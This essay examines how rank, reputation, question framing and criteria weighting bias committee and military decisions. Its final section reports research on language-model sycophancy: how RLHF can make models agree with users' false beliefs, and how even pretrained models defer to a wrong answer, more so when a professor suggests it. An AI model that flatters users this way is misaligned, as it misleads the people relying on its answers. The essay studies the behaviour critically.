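Comparison with the anonymous version separates a bonus for fame from a penalty for obscurity. The name of Smith, the laureate, lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points, and that of Inoua, the novice, raised it by about 17. The odds of avoiding rejection were 6.5 times as high with Smith's name as with Inoua's. Converted in the same way as the Google figures, this gap is about one standard deviation, roughly seven times the effect of job title on code ratings.

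Several things could explain why the gap is so much larger. Many reviewers would have known Smith's reputation, whereas the Principal Engineer was invented. A finance paper is also harder to judge than a short piece of code. The experiment used only one paper and one pair of names, and the names may have suggested different national or ethnic backgrounds as well as different degrees of fame. The figures are strong evidence of a bias in this case, but the bias might be much smaller for another paper by another famous author.

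Giving the name some weight can be reasonable, since nobody can tell from a manuscript alone whether its authors handled their data carefully. But that does not justify all the differences in the ratings. Reviewers rated six specific aspects of the paper, and all six ratings were higher with Smith's name than without any name. One of these aspects was whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which reviewers could judge by looking at them. Huber and colleagues think a halo effect is the most likely explanation.

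Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because the authors never learned who had reviewed the paper. Members of a hospital committee are not protected by anonymity, since they sit in the same room as the director and have to work with the consultant the next morning.

### Why junior people agree

A junior member may vote with the director out of fear of the consequences of disagreeing, out of respect for the director's judgement, or to look competent, and the vote is the same in each case.

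Fear is the most obvious motive, but employees can benefit from agreeing with a boss even when nobody is vindictive. The economist Canice Prendergast showed this in a 1993 theory of "yes men". In his model, a boss wants an employee to investigate a question but can't check the answer directly, so the boss compares it with their own opinion. An employee who can guess that opinion then has a reason to report it.

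Suppose the director's opinion about which of two proposals is better is right 70% of the time, a bed manager who investigates properly is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. If the director takes a match as a sign of good work, an honest bed manager gets credit 62% of the time, while one who repeats the director's opinion gets it every time. When the bed manager does this, the committee hears the director's opinion twice and loses one that is right 80% of the time.

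If the bed manager does not know what the director thinks, the same reward encourages honest work. When both proposals are equally likely to be better, a blind guess matches the director's opinion half the time, while an honest investigation matches it 62% of the time. A director who wants to learn from junior staff therefore has a practical reason to withhold their opinion at first. Prendergast also concluded that stronger rewards for performance can make employees less honest, so an organisation may sometimes do better with weaker ones.

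Wanting to look competent can lead people to agree with others even without a direct reward. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) tested a prediction from economic models of advisers who care about their reputation. In their set-up, an adviser announces the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of seven green and three blue balls. The adviser is equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time).

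A perfect adviser will say "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an adviser who says "green" has a 58% chance of being perfect (0.7/1.2), and one who says "blue" has a 38% chance (0.3/0.8). So a client who reasons correctly will think less of an adviser who gives the unexpected answer. An adviser who knows this may say "green" after seeing a blue ball. Likewise, if everybody at the hospital expects the fast-track lane to work, an analyst who finds that it doesn't may look like a poor one.

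This penalty applies only if the client never learns the truth. If the client finds out that the ball was blue, an adviser who said "blue" has a 67% chance of being perfect, and one who said "green" is certainly defective. A hospital that later compares advice with results therefore gives its staff a reason to report unwelcome findings.

Clients in the experiment did not penalise the adviser for unexpected answers. The 307 participants received free advice from a computerised adviser and could then pay for more. They were just as likely to buy after an unexpected answer as after an expected one, and about half did not change their opinion of the adviser's quality. Yet in an earlier experiment that Bregolin and colleagues cite, human advisers skewed their reports towards the likely colour. Some junior staff may similarly defer to their boss to avoid a loss of standing that they would not have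 suffered by disagreeing.

However, the participants had no reason to care whether a ball was green, whereas the director wants the lane to succeed. Bregolin and colleagues cite another study in which people rated financial advice significantly higher when it fitted their own view of how to invest. The director may react more like the people in that study.

Respect differs from the other two motives because a junior member who respects the director may be sincerely persuaded. That can make the junior member's opinion more accurate, but it leaves the committee with less independent evidence. A secret ballot would do little to change this. It protects members who are afraid to disagree openly, but those the director has persuaded would vote the same way in private.

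Senior opinion can change a proposal before any committee discusses it. The HR Director's *Feedback you receive for new ideas at work has a hierarchy* reports research in which employees developing ideas were more likely to use feedback if it came from senior people rather than peers, or if several people had made the same point. If three colleagues repeat a consultant's remark about a proposed discharge team, the bed manager may redesign the team around what is really one person's opinion.

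### Hierarchy and the choice of ideas

In many organisations, a middle manager must approve an idea before anyone with authority to fund it sees it. Reitzig and Sorenson (2013), in *Biases in the selection stage of bottom‐up strategy formulation*, analysed innovation proposals inside a multinational consumer-goods company and found that evaluators favoured ideas from their own part of it. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Innovation and the enemy within*, Sorenson calls these middle managers gatekeepers. This bias is loyalty to a unit, not deference to rank, but it matters most to people who cannot bypass the gatekeeper. The consultant can take an idea straight to the director, while the bed manager may first need the approval of an emergency department manager who prefers ideas from that department.

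An experiment at another multinational, a technology company, found no such favouritism. In *Blinded by the person?*, Dahlander, Thomas and colleagues (2023) had managers evaluate employees' real ideas, either with the proposer's name, unit and location or with no information about the proposer. The managers showed no bias against women or against people from other units or places, and hiding the information made no difference. An online experiment gave the same result.

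The experiment is better suited than company records to isolating bias, because ideas from a manager's own unit may differ from other ideas in ways the records do not show. But only 38 managers completed it. They were volunteers with some training in assessing ideas and may have had less to gain from their own unit's success than ordinary middle managers do. Dahlander and colleagues did not test rank, so their result does not contradict the findings on job titles and famous names.

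Hierarchy may even improve a choice. Keum and See (2017), in *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection*, combined a laboratory experiment with a study of products in the fashion industry. They found that more supervision harmed the generation of ideas but could help people choose among them, because, they argue, people under a supervisor are less inclined to push their own ideas. A committee of equals can also choose badly if each member promotes a favourite scheme.

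This benefit depends on who the supervisor is. A director with no favourite could restrain both the consultant and the bed manager. The director in the example prefers the lane, so supervision would restrain the bed manager but leave the director's preference unchecked. More broadly, Keum and See cite a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found hierarchy had a small negative effect on group performance, though the effect varied widely between tasks.

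### When the assessor is the senior person

Senior people also assess proposals themselves, and their rank may affect what they accept. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from questions in the researchers' own recent papers. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers. Each received up to five hypotheses and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they would be to pursue it.

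Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, whether the researchers measured seniority by citations, publications or years since the start of a scientist's career. Yet the most cited scientists did not rate the hypotheses as less novel, feasible or likely to be true. The difference in willingness was small. The coefficient for a scientist's citation percentile was −0.16, so if that percentile runs from 0 to 1, the most cited scientists were about a sixth of a point less willing than the least cited on a nine-point scale. Willingness rose by about 0.31 points with each extra point in the rating of how likely a hypothesis was to be true.

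Bao and colleagues describe this as a reluctance that the quality of the ideas does not explain. It could be a bias against machine-generated ideas, or it could reflect opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up to do something. Suppose a young researcher and a senior one both rate a hypothesis 6 out of 10. The young researcher's next best project is worth 5, while the senior one has a large laboratory and a project worth 7. The young researcher should take up the hypothesis and the senior one should decline it, even though they agree about its merits.

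The laureate experiment offers some support for the opportunity cost explanation. Researchers with more citations were less likely to agree to review the paper, and Huber and colleagues attribute this mainly to the value of those researchers' time. Those who agreed made no harsher recommendations than other reviewers. The paper in this experiment was written by humans.

The survey doesn't show whether senior scientists were reluctant because the hypotheses came from AI, since every respondent knew that they did. Senior scientists might have been just as reluctant to pursue a colleague's suggestions. Respondents also only stated their intentions, without having to commit any time or money. A better test would randomly describe the same hypothesis as coming from a person or a machine, and ask senior scientists whether someone else should pursue it. If they recommended it to others as readily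 as junior scientists did, lack of time would be the more likely reason for their own refusal.

The wording of the question matters in a hospital for the same reason. A senior consultant who would not want to run the discharge team may still think the hospital should have one. If a committee asks "Would you take this on?", the consultant will answer based on their own availability.

Scientists of every rank were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated such hypotheses as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. In deciding what to pursue, they gave a point for likely truth about two and a half times as much weight as a point for novelty. Their preference may partly reflect knowledge, since people can best judge what will work in the area they know. But an assessor can also reject a proposal because it is unfamiliar, while sincerely believing that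 they considered only its chances of success.

Some evidence suggests that scientists grow more attached to familiar work as they age. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports a study in which older scientists produced fewer disruptive ideas than younger ones, which it calls a "nostalgia effect". In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, co-author James Evans offers a social explanation, that other people push well-known scholars to return to the work that made them famous. The study examines the ideas scientists produce, so it is only indirect evidence about how they judge other people's ideas.

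Similar rank may also matter. Schweisfurth, Schöttl and colleagues (2023) found that when employees at a large industrial manufacturer voted with company money on one another's ideas, they overvalued those from colleagues close to their own level. A committee of only senior staff could therefore favour the consultant's plan without deferring to anyone. In the Microsoft experiment, however, senior reviewers did not favour senior authors significantly more than junior reviewers did. This may be because the Microsoft reviewers had no money to allocate and no real colleagues to support.

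### Whether a machine now acts as a senior voice

A program's verdict may influence a committee much as a senior member's opinion does. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared AI advice with another sign of authority, the prestige of a scientific journal. In preregistered experiments, 977 people (Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals) decided which abstracts to include in a systematic review, which collects all the research relevant to a question. Some saw an AI recommend the abstracts, some saw it disapprove of them, and others had no AI. Each person also saw some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one, and some with no journal.

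The AI's verdict had a strong effect in all three groups. The journal's prestige had little effect, except that people included more irrelevant abstracts when these supposedly came from a prestigious journal.

The comparison between AI advice and journal prestige is uneven, so it doesn't show that AI now has more authority than traditional prestige. The AI gave an opinion on the abstract a participant was judging, whereas a journal's name is only a general credential and has almost no bearing on whether an abstract is relevant to a particular question. A fairer test would compare the AI's recommendation with the same recommendation from a professor. The earlier experiments with teachers and military cadets did compare an AI with a human adviser, and the human's advice had nearly as much influence as the AI's, or just as much.

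A machine's authority also comes from a different source than a senior colleague's. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026) found that whether people treated AI as an authority depended mainly on how much they trusted automation in general. The program therefore has no fixed rank on the committee, and one member may treat it like a professor while another treats it like a trainee.

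Expertise may offer little protection against the influence of AI advice. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment in which people screened innovations with AI recommendations, which had similar effects on experts and non-experts. Participants who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for failing a proposal on objective criteria overrode it more often, especially when those reasons were given in prose.

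People have less reason to fear a program than to fear the director, because a program cannot block anybody's promotion. But it can give the director's opinion extra weight. A junior member who might otherwise have questioned the director could find it harder to do so when the program's score supports the director's opinion. In the Microsoft experiment, engineers rated code no better and no worse when they read that AI had helped to write it, which suggests that this influence comes from the machine's verdict and not from its mere involvement.

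### Hiding the proposer's name

Removing a name is the most direct way to stop it from affecting a rating. In the laureate experiment, reviewers who saw no name rejected the paper less often than those who saw the novice's and more often than those who saw the laureate's. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences and similarly found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the articles when reviewers could see authors' names. However, the conferences chose for themselves whether to show names, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap.

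Blind review works only if assessors cannot guess who the author is. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues hid authors' names from 300 Google engineers during 5,217 code reviews. The engineers correctly guessed the author 77% of the time in ordinary reviews, which mostly take place within a team, but only 5% of the time in reviews of coding style, where the company assigns a reviewer at random from a large pool.

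The experiment did not test whether blind review reduced bias, but reviewers' guesses about who wrote each proposal suggest that its effect would be limited. Suppose a senior title is worth 0.148 whether reviewers see it or guess it. If they guess the author correctly in 77% of cases, hiding the title removes the bonus in only 23%, which lowers the average from 0.148 to about 0.114. Colleagues who have heard the bed manager talk about discharge for a year will guess correctly nearly every time. The hospital would do better to send both proposals to assessors at another hospital.

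Blind review also makes it harder to ask questions. The Google engineers reported that it made them think less about the balance of power between author and reviewer, but hindered direct conversation. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend letting reviewers reveal the author's name when they need to and showing it to everyone once the review is over. An assessor who needs to know how many nurses the discharge team requires could then ask the bed manager, perhaps after recording a first rating.

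An anonymous proposal still reflects the advantages its author had in preparing it. A consultant may have a data analyst, better access to records and years of practice at writing for committees. Other groups may differ in similar ways. Dahlander and colleagues cite a study of applications to the Gates Foundation in which women received lower scores even though the reviewers did not know who had applied. Hiding rank will also make some ratings less accurate when rank provides information that the text lacks.

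In the laureate experiment, reviewers who agreed to read the paper knowing that Inoua, the novice, was the author were gentler than those who found out later. When reviewers knew from the start, his name was no longer a statistically significant disadvantage compared with fully blind review. People who volunteer to read a junior colleague's proposal may be more sympathetic to it, so a committee that assigns assessors at random could remove some goodwill as well as the bias.

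### Letting junior members speak first

Blind review does not prevent a director from influencing others by praising the proposed lane at the start of a meeting. A common remedy is to have junior members speak first, so that their judgements stay at least partly independent.

Suppose the director is right 70% of the time and four junior members are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors. If the director speaks first and everyone else agrees, the committee is right 70% of the time. If all five vote on their own judgement and the majority wins, the committee is right 78% of the time. The gain is smaller if the members rely on the same evidence.

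But speaking order alone does not make the judgements independent, because later speakers still hear earlier ones. If everyone copies the first speaker, starting with a junior member makes the committee right only 65% of the time, which is worse than copying the director. The order also achieves little when people already know what the director wants. And a junior member who hopes to look competent may give the expected answer even when speaking first.

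Asking everyone to write down a judgement before the discussion prevents copying. Keum and See cite an experiment that compared ordinary group brainstorming with a hybrid in which people worked alone before joining a group. The hybrid groups produced more ideas and selected better ones, although neither kind of group was good at identifying its best ideas. The experiment did not involve bosses and subordinates, so it supports having people think separately first but does not show whether this protects junior people.

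However, people tend to defend what they have written, and sending the director a signed note is no safer than speaking aloud. The chair could collect the notes without names and read out the reasons on each side before anyone speaks. In a small committee, the director may still recognise an argument about beds as the bed manager's.

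## Defining the problem to suit a favoured solution

Collecting anonymous views before a discussion does little good if the committee's question already favours one answer. Suppose the hospital director asks, "How can we see patients with minor complaints sooner?" This question leaves out patients who are waiting for a bed, so the members could read all the evidence fairly and correctly conclude that a fast-track lane would be a better answer than a discharge team.

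This is solution-first framing, which slants the question, whereas confirmation bias slants how people read the evidence. To tell the two biases apart, the hospital could give the same question and evidence to outsiders who have no favourite. If the outsiders prefer the discharge team, the committee probably misread the evidence. If they also prefer the lane, but change their minds when the question becomes "How can we shorten waits for all emergency patients?", the original wording determined the choice.

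### Choosing weights to get a result

Criteria can favour a solution as effectively as a question can. Suppose the hospital scores each proposal from 0 to 10 on speed, cost and safety, with higher numbers always better, and a program calculates the weighted average:

| Proposal | Speed | Cost | Safety | Equal weights | Weights of 50, 25 and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast-track lane | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.00 | 6.75 |
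| B: discharge team | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6.67 | 6.25 |

With equal weights, the discharge team wins, but if speed counts for half, the lane wins with the same scores. The program calculates both results correctly, so a member who is wary of automation bias and checks all the arithmetic will find no error, even if somebody chose the weights to favour the lane.

The lane is 4 points ahead on speed and 3 points behind on both cost and safety. If speed has a weight of s, the lane's lead is 4s − 3(1 − s), or 7s − 3, which is positive when s is above 3/7, or about 43%. It doesn't matter how the committee divides the remaining weight between cost and safety. A director who wants the lane therefore only has to persuade the committee to give speed at least 43% of the weight.

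Equal weights can also favour one solution. Suppose the committee splits speed into "time until a doctor sees the patient" and "time until the patient leaves", and the lane scores 9 on both while the discharge team scores 5 on both. With four equally weighted criteria, the lane wins by 6.75 to 6.25, as it did when speed was a single criterion that counted for half.

A weight of 50% for speed could still be right, for instance if delay were the main danger to patients. It is solution-first framing only if someone chose it because of the proposal it favours, and one cannot tell that from the number alone. Changing the weights after the scores are known is more suspicious, especially if it changes the winner.

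### Solutions looking for problems

This kind of framing can happen without anyone planning it. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, described organisations with unclear or inconsistent goals, members who do not fully understand how the organisation gets its results, and decision-makers who come and go. They had universities mainly in mind, but thought the description fitted part of what almost any organisation does.

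In their model, four fairly independent streams flow through such an organisation. Problems are whatever worries people, from long waits to their own careers. Solutions are things somebody already has to offer. Participants move between decisions as other work demands their time. Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect the organisation to decide something, such as the annual budget. Each occasion is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

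Suppose the hospital has money left that it must spend by the end of March. The consultant already has a plan for a fast-track lane, a newspaper has just reported the long waits, and the bed manager is on leave. The lane becomes the solution to the waits. Six months earlier, the consultant might have offered the same plan as a way to recruit doctors. Everyone involved could be sincere, because timing largely determined which problem the plan was matched to.

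Cohen and colleagues also built a computer simulation with ten choices, twenty problems and ten participants. They ran it 324 times with different workloads and organisational structures. Participants sometimes made a choice by working through the problems attached to it. At other times, they made it quickly before any problem became attached (decision by "oversight"), or after the problems had moved to another choice (decision by "flight"). On average, participants completed nine of the ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only 40% of choices resolved any problem.

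The simulation shows how an organisation can keep making decisions without solving much, at least under its assumptions. It does not test the idea that solutions look for problems, because its solutions have no content or supporters. The program represents them by a single number, 0.6, that determines how much of the participants' effort is effective. The evidence for the idea comes from the studies of universities on which the model is based.

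The philosopher Abraham Kaplan gave a different reason for such matches in 1964. Under his law of the instrument, a small boy with a hammer will find that everything needs pounding. Kaplan was writing about scientists, who tend to formulate problems so that the solution requires the techniques they are good at. An emergency consultant may similarly attribute long waits to patient flow within the department they know. The bed manager may make the same mistake by blaming a shortage of beds. Neither needs to gain from their proposal to make this mistake, so a rule about declaring interests would not reveal it.

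### How managers' decisions began and fared

The management researcher Paul Nutt spent two decades collecting real decisions to find out how managers made them and what happened next. Nutt (1993), in *The Formulation Processes and Tactics Used in Organizational Decision Making*, examined 163 cases and distinguished decisions that began with an idea, an issue or an objective from those in which managers reframed the situation. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, covered 356 decisions in American and Canadian organisations, including many hospitals, and followed each for two years:

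| How managers set the direction | Share of decisions | Still in use after two years | Still in full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a ready-made idea | 37% | 56% | 42% |
| Analysed a problem | 26% | 55% | 44% |
| Set an objective | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| Showed that performance fell short of a norm | 7% | 96% | 92% |

One company that began with an idea accepted a licence to sell a solar heat pump in exchange for developing one of its parts, a heat wheel. It searched for a suitable material for eight years without finding one. Nobody checked whether the pump would increase sales, and subordinates were reluctant to report that it did not work. Nutt thinks the managers should have asked a broader question, such as how to find a product that would complement their air-conditioning business.

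Starting with a problem rather than a solution did not help managers at an Ohio agency, because they defined the problem too narrowly. The agency had a growing backlog of benefit appeals, so they looked for faster ways to handle them and decided to process similar claims in groups. The backlog kept growing until a claim took a year. The director then discovered that a loophole in the law had made more people eligible. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson cite a 1981 analysis of 33 case histories from large American companies, in which 75% of problems had to be reformulated.

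Nutt's figures are weaker evidence about good decisions than they appear. His main measure of success was whether the organisation put a decision to use, so a harmful plan that managers kept using counts as a success. He also observed the methods managers chose rather than assigning methods at random. Managers who could show that performance fell short of a norm may have had a stronger case for change from the start, and only 26 decisions were of this kind. The difference in success between starting with an idea and setting an objective rests on 238 decisions and is unlikely to be due to chance, but easier situations could explain some of it.

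Nutt (1998), in *Framing Strategic Decisions*, similarly found that decisions were more successful when the claims that prompted them concerned performance. The 352 decisions in that study probably overlap with the 356, so it adds little independent support. More fundamentally, Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) question whether researchers can treat organisational decisions as separate, identifiable events at all. If the heat pump project was dozens of small commitments over eight years, counting it as one failed decision is partly the researcher's judgement.

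### Testing only the commander's favourite plan

Military planners have formal procedures for comparing solutions, but a commander's preference can still determine what they test. Under American doctrine, a staff should develop several possible plans, called courses of action, and try each one in a wargame, in which people make decisions for both sides. Appleget, Kline and Burks, who teach wargaming at the US Naval Postgraduate School, explain that the staff should test each plan against both the enemy's most likely response and its most dangerous one, so three plans require six wargames.

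They write that in practice a combatant command, one of the highest American military headquarters, holds at best one wargame per plan, which tests the commander's favourite course of action against the most likely enemy response. They give no counts to support this, and they run courses that would help to fix the problem. But their explanation, that staffs lack the time and skills to hold more wargames, is plausible.

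Even a fair wargame can mislead the commander if the staff tests plans only against the enemy's likely response. Suppose the favourite plan has an 80% chance of success against that response but only 20% against the dangerous one, while an alternative has chances of 70% and 60%. If the enemy chooses the dangerous response three times in ten, the favourite succeeds 62% of the time (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) and the alternative 67%. The wargame will accurately show that the favourite does well against the likely response, but not that the alternative is better overall. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tried out the fast-track lane on a quiet day in June and never considered a January night when every ward is full.

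Listing more plans does not help if the staff never intends to use them. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired army major who has taught the planning process, describes staffs that habitually produce the plan the commander directed, with "two throwaways", so the commander appears to choose from three plans but has only one. Brender argues that real alternatives are worth the effort even if the commander rejects them, because they can serve as backup plans or help to deceive the enemy.

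In Brender's own method, planners judge each plan by how much it reduces the main risks to the operation. Risks to the mission always count for more than risks to the troops, but planners are free to decide how much more. They could therefore choose weights that favour the plan they already prefer.

A small change in the weights given to criteria can change which plan is recommended. Schropfer (2016), an army captain, gives an example in which a staff ranks two plans on four criteria, multiplies each rank by a weight and recommends the plan with the lower total. Plan A comes first on the most important criterion and second on the other three. With weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1, both plans total 18, and the staff recommends plan A because it is better on the most important criterion. If the largest weight is 5 instead of 6, plan A totals 17 and plan B wins with 16.

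Schropfer recommends keeping the largest weight below the sum of the others, so that no criterion can decide the result alone. This prevents one form of manipulation, but it would be a bad rule if one criterion mattered more than all the others together. Weighting can also go wrong even when nobody favours a particular solution. An April 2016 revision of the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) corrected errors in its instructions for weighting criteria.

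### Options that never reach the decider

Software can remove options before the people choosing see them. Suppose the hospital has twelve proposals, and its program shows the committee only those with a weighted average above 6.5. If speed counts for half, the fast-track lane makes the list with 6.75 and the discharge team misses it with 6.25. With equal weights, the reverse happens. Either way, the members may judge the listed proposals carefully without knowing that a serious rival exists.

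*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes this danger in military targeting. A program searches images and highlights one building, and the commander then approves a target instead of choosing one. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this from automation bias, which he defines as giving the wrong weight to visible options. The two overlap, since automation bias in the usual sense includes errors of omission. But the distinction affects the remedy, because telling a commander to be sceptical of the highlighted building does not reveal the other buildings.

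In a training exercise that Talbert took part in, an AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras was meant to track someone who left by a side exit in a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera below others with better matches. After another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised their uneven walk. The analyst could correct the omission only because the original footage was still available. A hospital committee would need the full list of twelve proposals to correct a similar omission.

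A program that drafts plans can also narrow the choice by giving people a first plan that they then try to repair. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, a system based on the language model GPT-4o. Its first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, yet one member still defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

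In another exercise that month, students had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. None of them addressed Taiwan, and neither did the AI, whose instructions had not mentioned it. The exercise shows that consulting an AI does not guarantee that a missing issue will be raised. Wilcox and Metcalf, who call their evidence anecdotal, conclude more broadly that such models cannot reason their way to considerations absent from the material they receive. One exercise with a model from 2024 cannot establish that, and the students missed Taiwan too.

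Other exercises suggest that AI can widen the choice. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that AI-assisted wargames in the American armed forces significantly increased the number of options that planners explored. Small Wars Journal describes exercises in which AI worked out the results of moves in minutes instead of hours. This could help a staff that tests only one plan because it has no time for the other five wargames.

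AI can also challenge a staff's first impression. In a wargame described by Small Wars Journal (2026), three friendly companies had to hold more than five enemy companies in place. The AI calculated that the friendly force would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%, which the staff considered too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, they learned that it had used the army's own reference tables to account for air and artillery support. The tables could still be wrong about a real battle, but the staff now had something specific to check. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that students at the college met to validate the enemy reactions that the AI produced.

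These accounts are compatible with the more worrying ones, because the effect depends on what people ask the software to do. A program that must produce one recommendation hides the alternatives, while one that tests many plans quickly can reveal them. But a program could also produce twenty versions of the commander's favourite plan, so the number of options is a poor measure of breadth. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several courses of action, and warns against relying too much on metrics and algorithmic output. A staff could check whether such a system offers a real choice by asking which assumptions all its plans share.

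### When it makes sense to start from a solution

Starting from a solution can save time, and long analysis has drawbacks too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”* quotes the businessman Ross Perot's complaint that when people at General Motors saw a snake, they hired a consultant on snakes, formed a committee and most likely did nothing.

Experienced people also have good reasons to use tools they know. An article in War Room, a US Army War College publication, describes the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experts decide quickly. They recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones, think of an action that fits, and imagine how it would turn out before taking it. This works well in familiar situations. In uncertain ones, the article warns, people can come to see every problem as one their familiar tools will solve. It cites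 Philip Tetlock's finding that years of experience had virtually no correlation with accuracy in judging geopolitical situations.

A proposed solution can also help people discover what they want. Cohen and colleagues argue that members of an organisation often do not know what the question is until they know the answer. The hospital committee might begin by caring about the average wait, then see that the plan for the lane would do nothing for the sickest patients and realise that helping them is also a goal, though nobody had written it down.

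These benefits depend on the committee's willingness to drop the solution. A month's trial of the lane with existing staff would be a sensible start if similar lanes had worked in similar hospitals, the trial were cheap to reverse and its results would soon be clear. Building a permanent lane for £500,000 on the same evidence would be much harder to defend, because the committee could not easily undo the decision. The saving in time may also be smaller than it looks. Nutt found that managers who imposed ready-made ideas often had to modify them repeatedly and spend time winning support, while those who first justified the need to act finished much sooner.

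### Setting the criteria first

The most direct remedy is to set the criteria and their weights before anyone sees the options. In Marine Corps University's training course *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander specifies the criteria before the wargame but after the staff has developed the plans. This stops the commander from adjusting the criteria to fit the results of the wargame, but not from choosing criteria that suit a plan they already like.

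At the hospital, the director has favoured the lane all along, so an early deadline for setting the weights would not be enough. Instead, each member could choose weights privately and the chair could average them. If three members give speed 50, 35 and 30%, the average is about 38%, which is below the 43% needed for the lane to outscore the discharge team. One member's enthusiasm would then no longer decide the result. Averaging would not help if all three already wanted the lane.

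Fixed criteria also make it harder to learn from the proposals. A committee that discovers halfway through that it cares about the sickest patients should be able to add a criterion for them. This carries little risk of manipulation if the committee rescores every proposal, records the reason for the change and reports the results under both the old and the new criteria.

Stating the problem without naming a solution helps, but it didn't stop the Ohio agency from defining its problem badly. Nutt's findings support stating the desired result instead. When an insurer threatened to cut its payments to one hospital, for example, the chief executive set a target for reducing costs and let each department decide how to meet it. The emergency committee could aim to shorten the average stay for all patients without increasing harm. Even an objective can favour a solution, as the four-hour target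 does, so the committee should ask which patients would be left out if the objective were met. Nutt also warns that an objective beyond an organisation's resources can frustrate people and lead to failure.

Software can recalculate the result under other weights almost instantly. The members do not have to agree on an exact weight for speed. If they all think it should be between 25 and 40%, the discharge team scores highest throughout that range. If they think anything from 30 to 60% is reasonable, the highest-scoring option depends on the weight chosen, and the committee has to discuss how much speed matters.

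This check does not test the scores themselves. If the discharge team's safety score should be 6 instead of 8, its average with equal weights drops to 6.0, level with the lane. Recalculation also leaves out any proposal that a manager or a program removed earlier, even one that would have ranked first. For example, a plan to open an evening discharge lounge with scores of 7, 8 and 8 would beat both the lane and the discharge team under either set of weights. Someone therefore has to look for further options before the scoring begins. In Nutt's cases, managers considered several options in fewer than one decision in five, and their success rate was 70% when they did and 56% when they did not.

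## How machine advice can strengthen these biases

A director who wants to justify the fast-track lane can ask a language model to compare it with the discharge team. The model's answer may favour the director's view, or that of a consultant whose report the director attaches. A program trained on the hospital's past decisions may repeat any favouritism in those decisions. Either program's answer can make one person's preference look like the result of an independent check.

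### How training on approval can produce agreement

A language model's sycophancy comes partly from its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant during post-training. They show it examples of good answers and often ask people which of two answers they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences as scores, and developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

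Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, their result reduces to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × (score for agreeing − score for correcting))

The number β is the strength of the training. Suppose the director says something false about fast-track lanes, and the model would agree in 40% of its answers before this stage, which is odds of 2:3. If agreement scores enough above correction to double the odds, they become 4:3, and the model agrees 57% of the time. If correction scores higher by the same margin, agreement falls to 25%. Doubling the odds for a model that agreed 1% of the time would raise agreement to only 2%, so training has little effect where the model already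 almost always answers correctly.

The reward model's scores can favour agreement if the people who compared the answers did. A preference for agreement in most comparisons does not guarantee this, because lopsided splits count for more. Suppose 55% of people prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine comparisons, and only 5% prefer it in a tenth. The reward model in effect averages the log odds, which are about 0.2 in each of the nine comparisons and −2.9 in the tenth. The average is about −0.11, so the scores favour correction.

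People may prefer answers that agree with the user, either because agreement seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

The researchers tested how often agreeing replies score higher than correcting ones. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies of each kind per question, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on approval can therefore make a model more truthful on one question and more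 sycophantic on another. Overall, a model trained with RLHF agreed with wrong suggestions more often than it had before RLHF.

### Agreement with other causes

Language models show some deference even before they are trained on people's ratings of their answers. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from pretrained models to finished assistants. They gave each version multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence that named a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". The added sentence moved even the pretrained models towards the wrong answer, and it moved them more when it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong.

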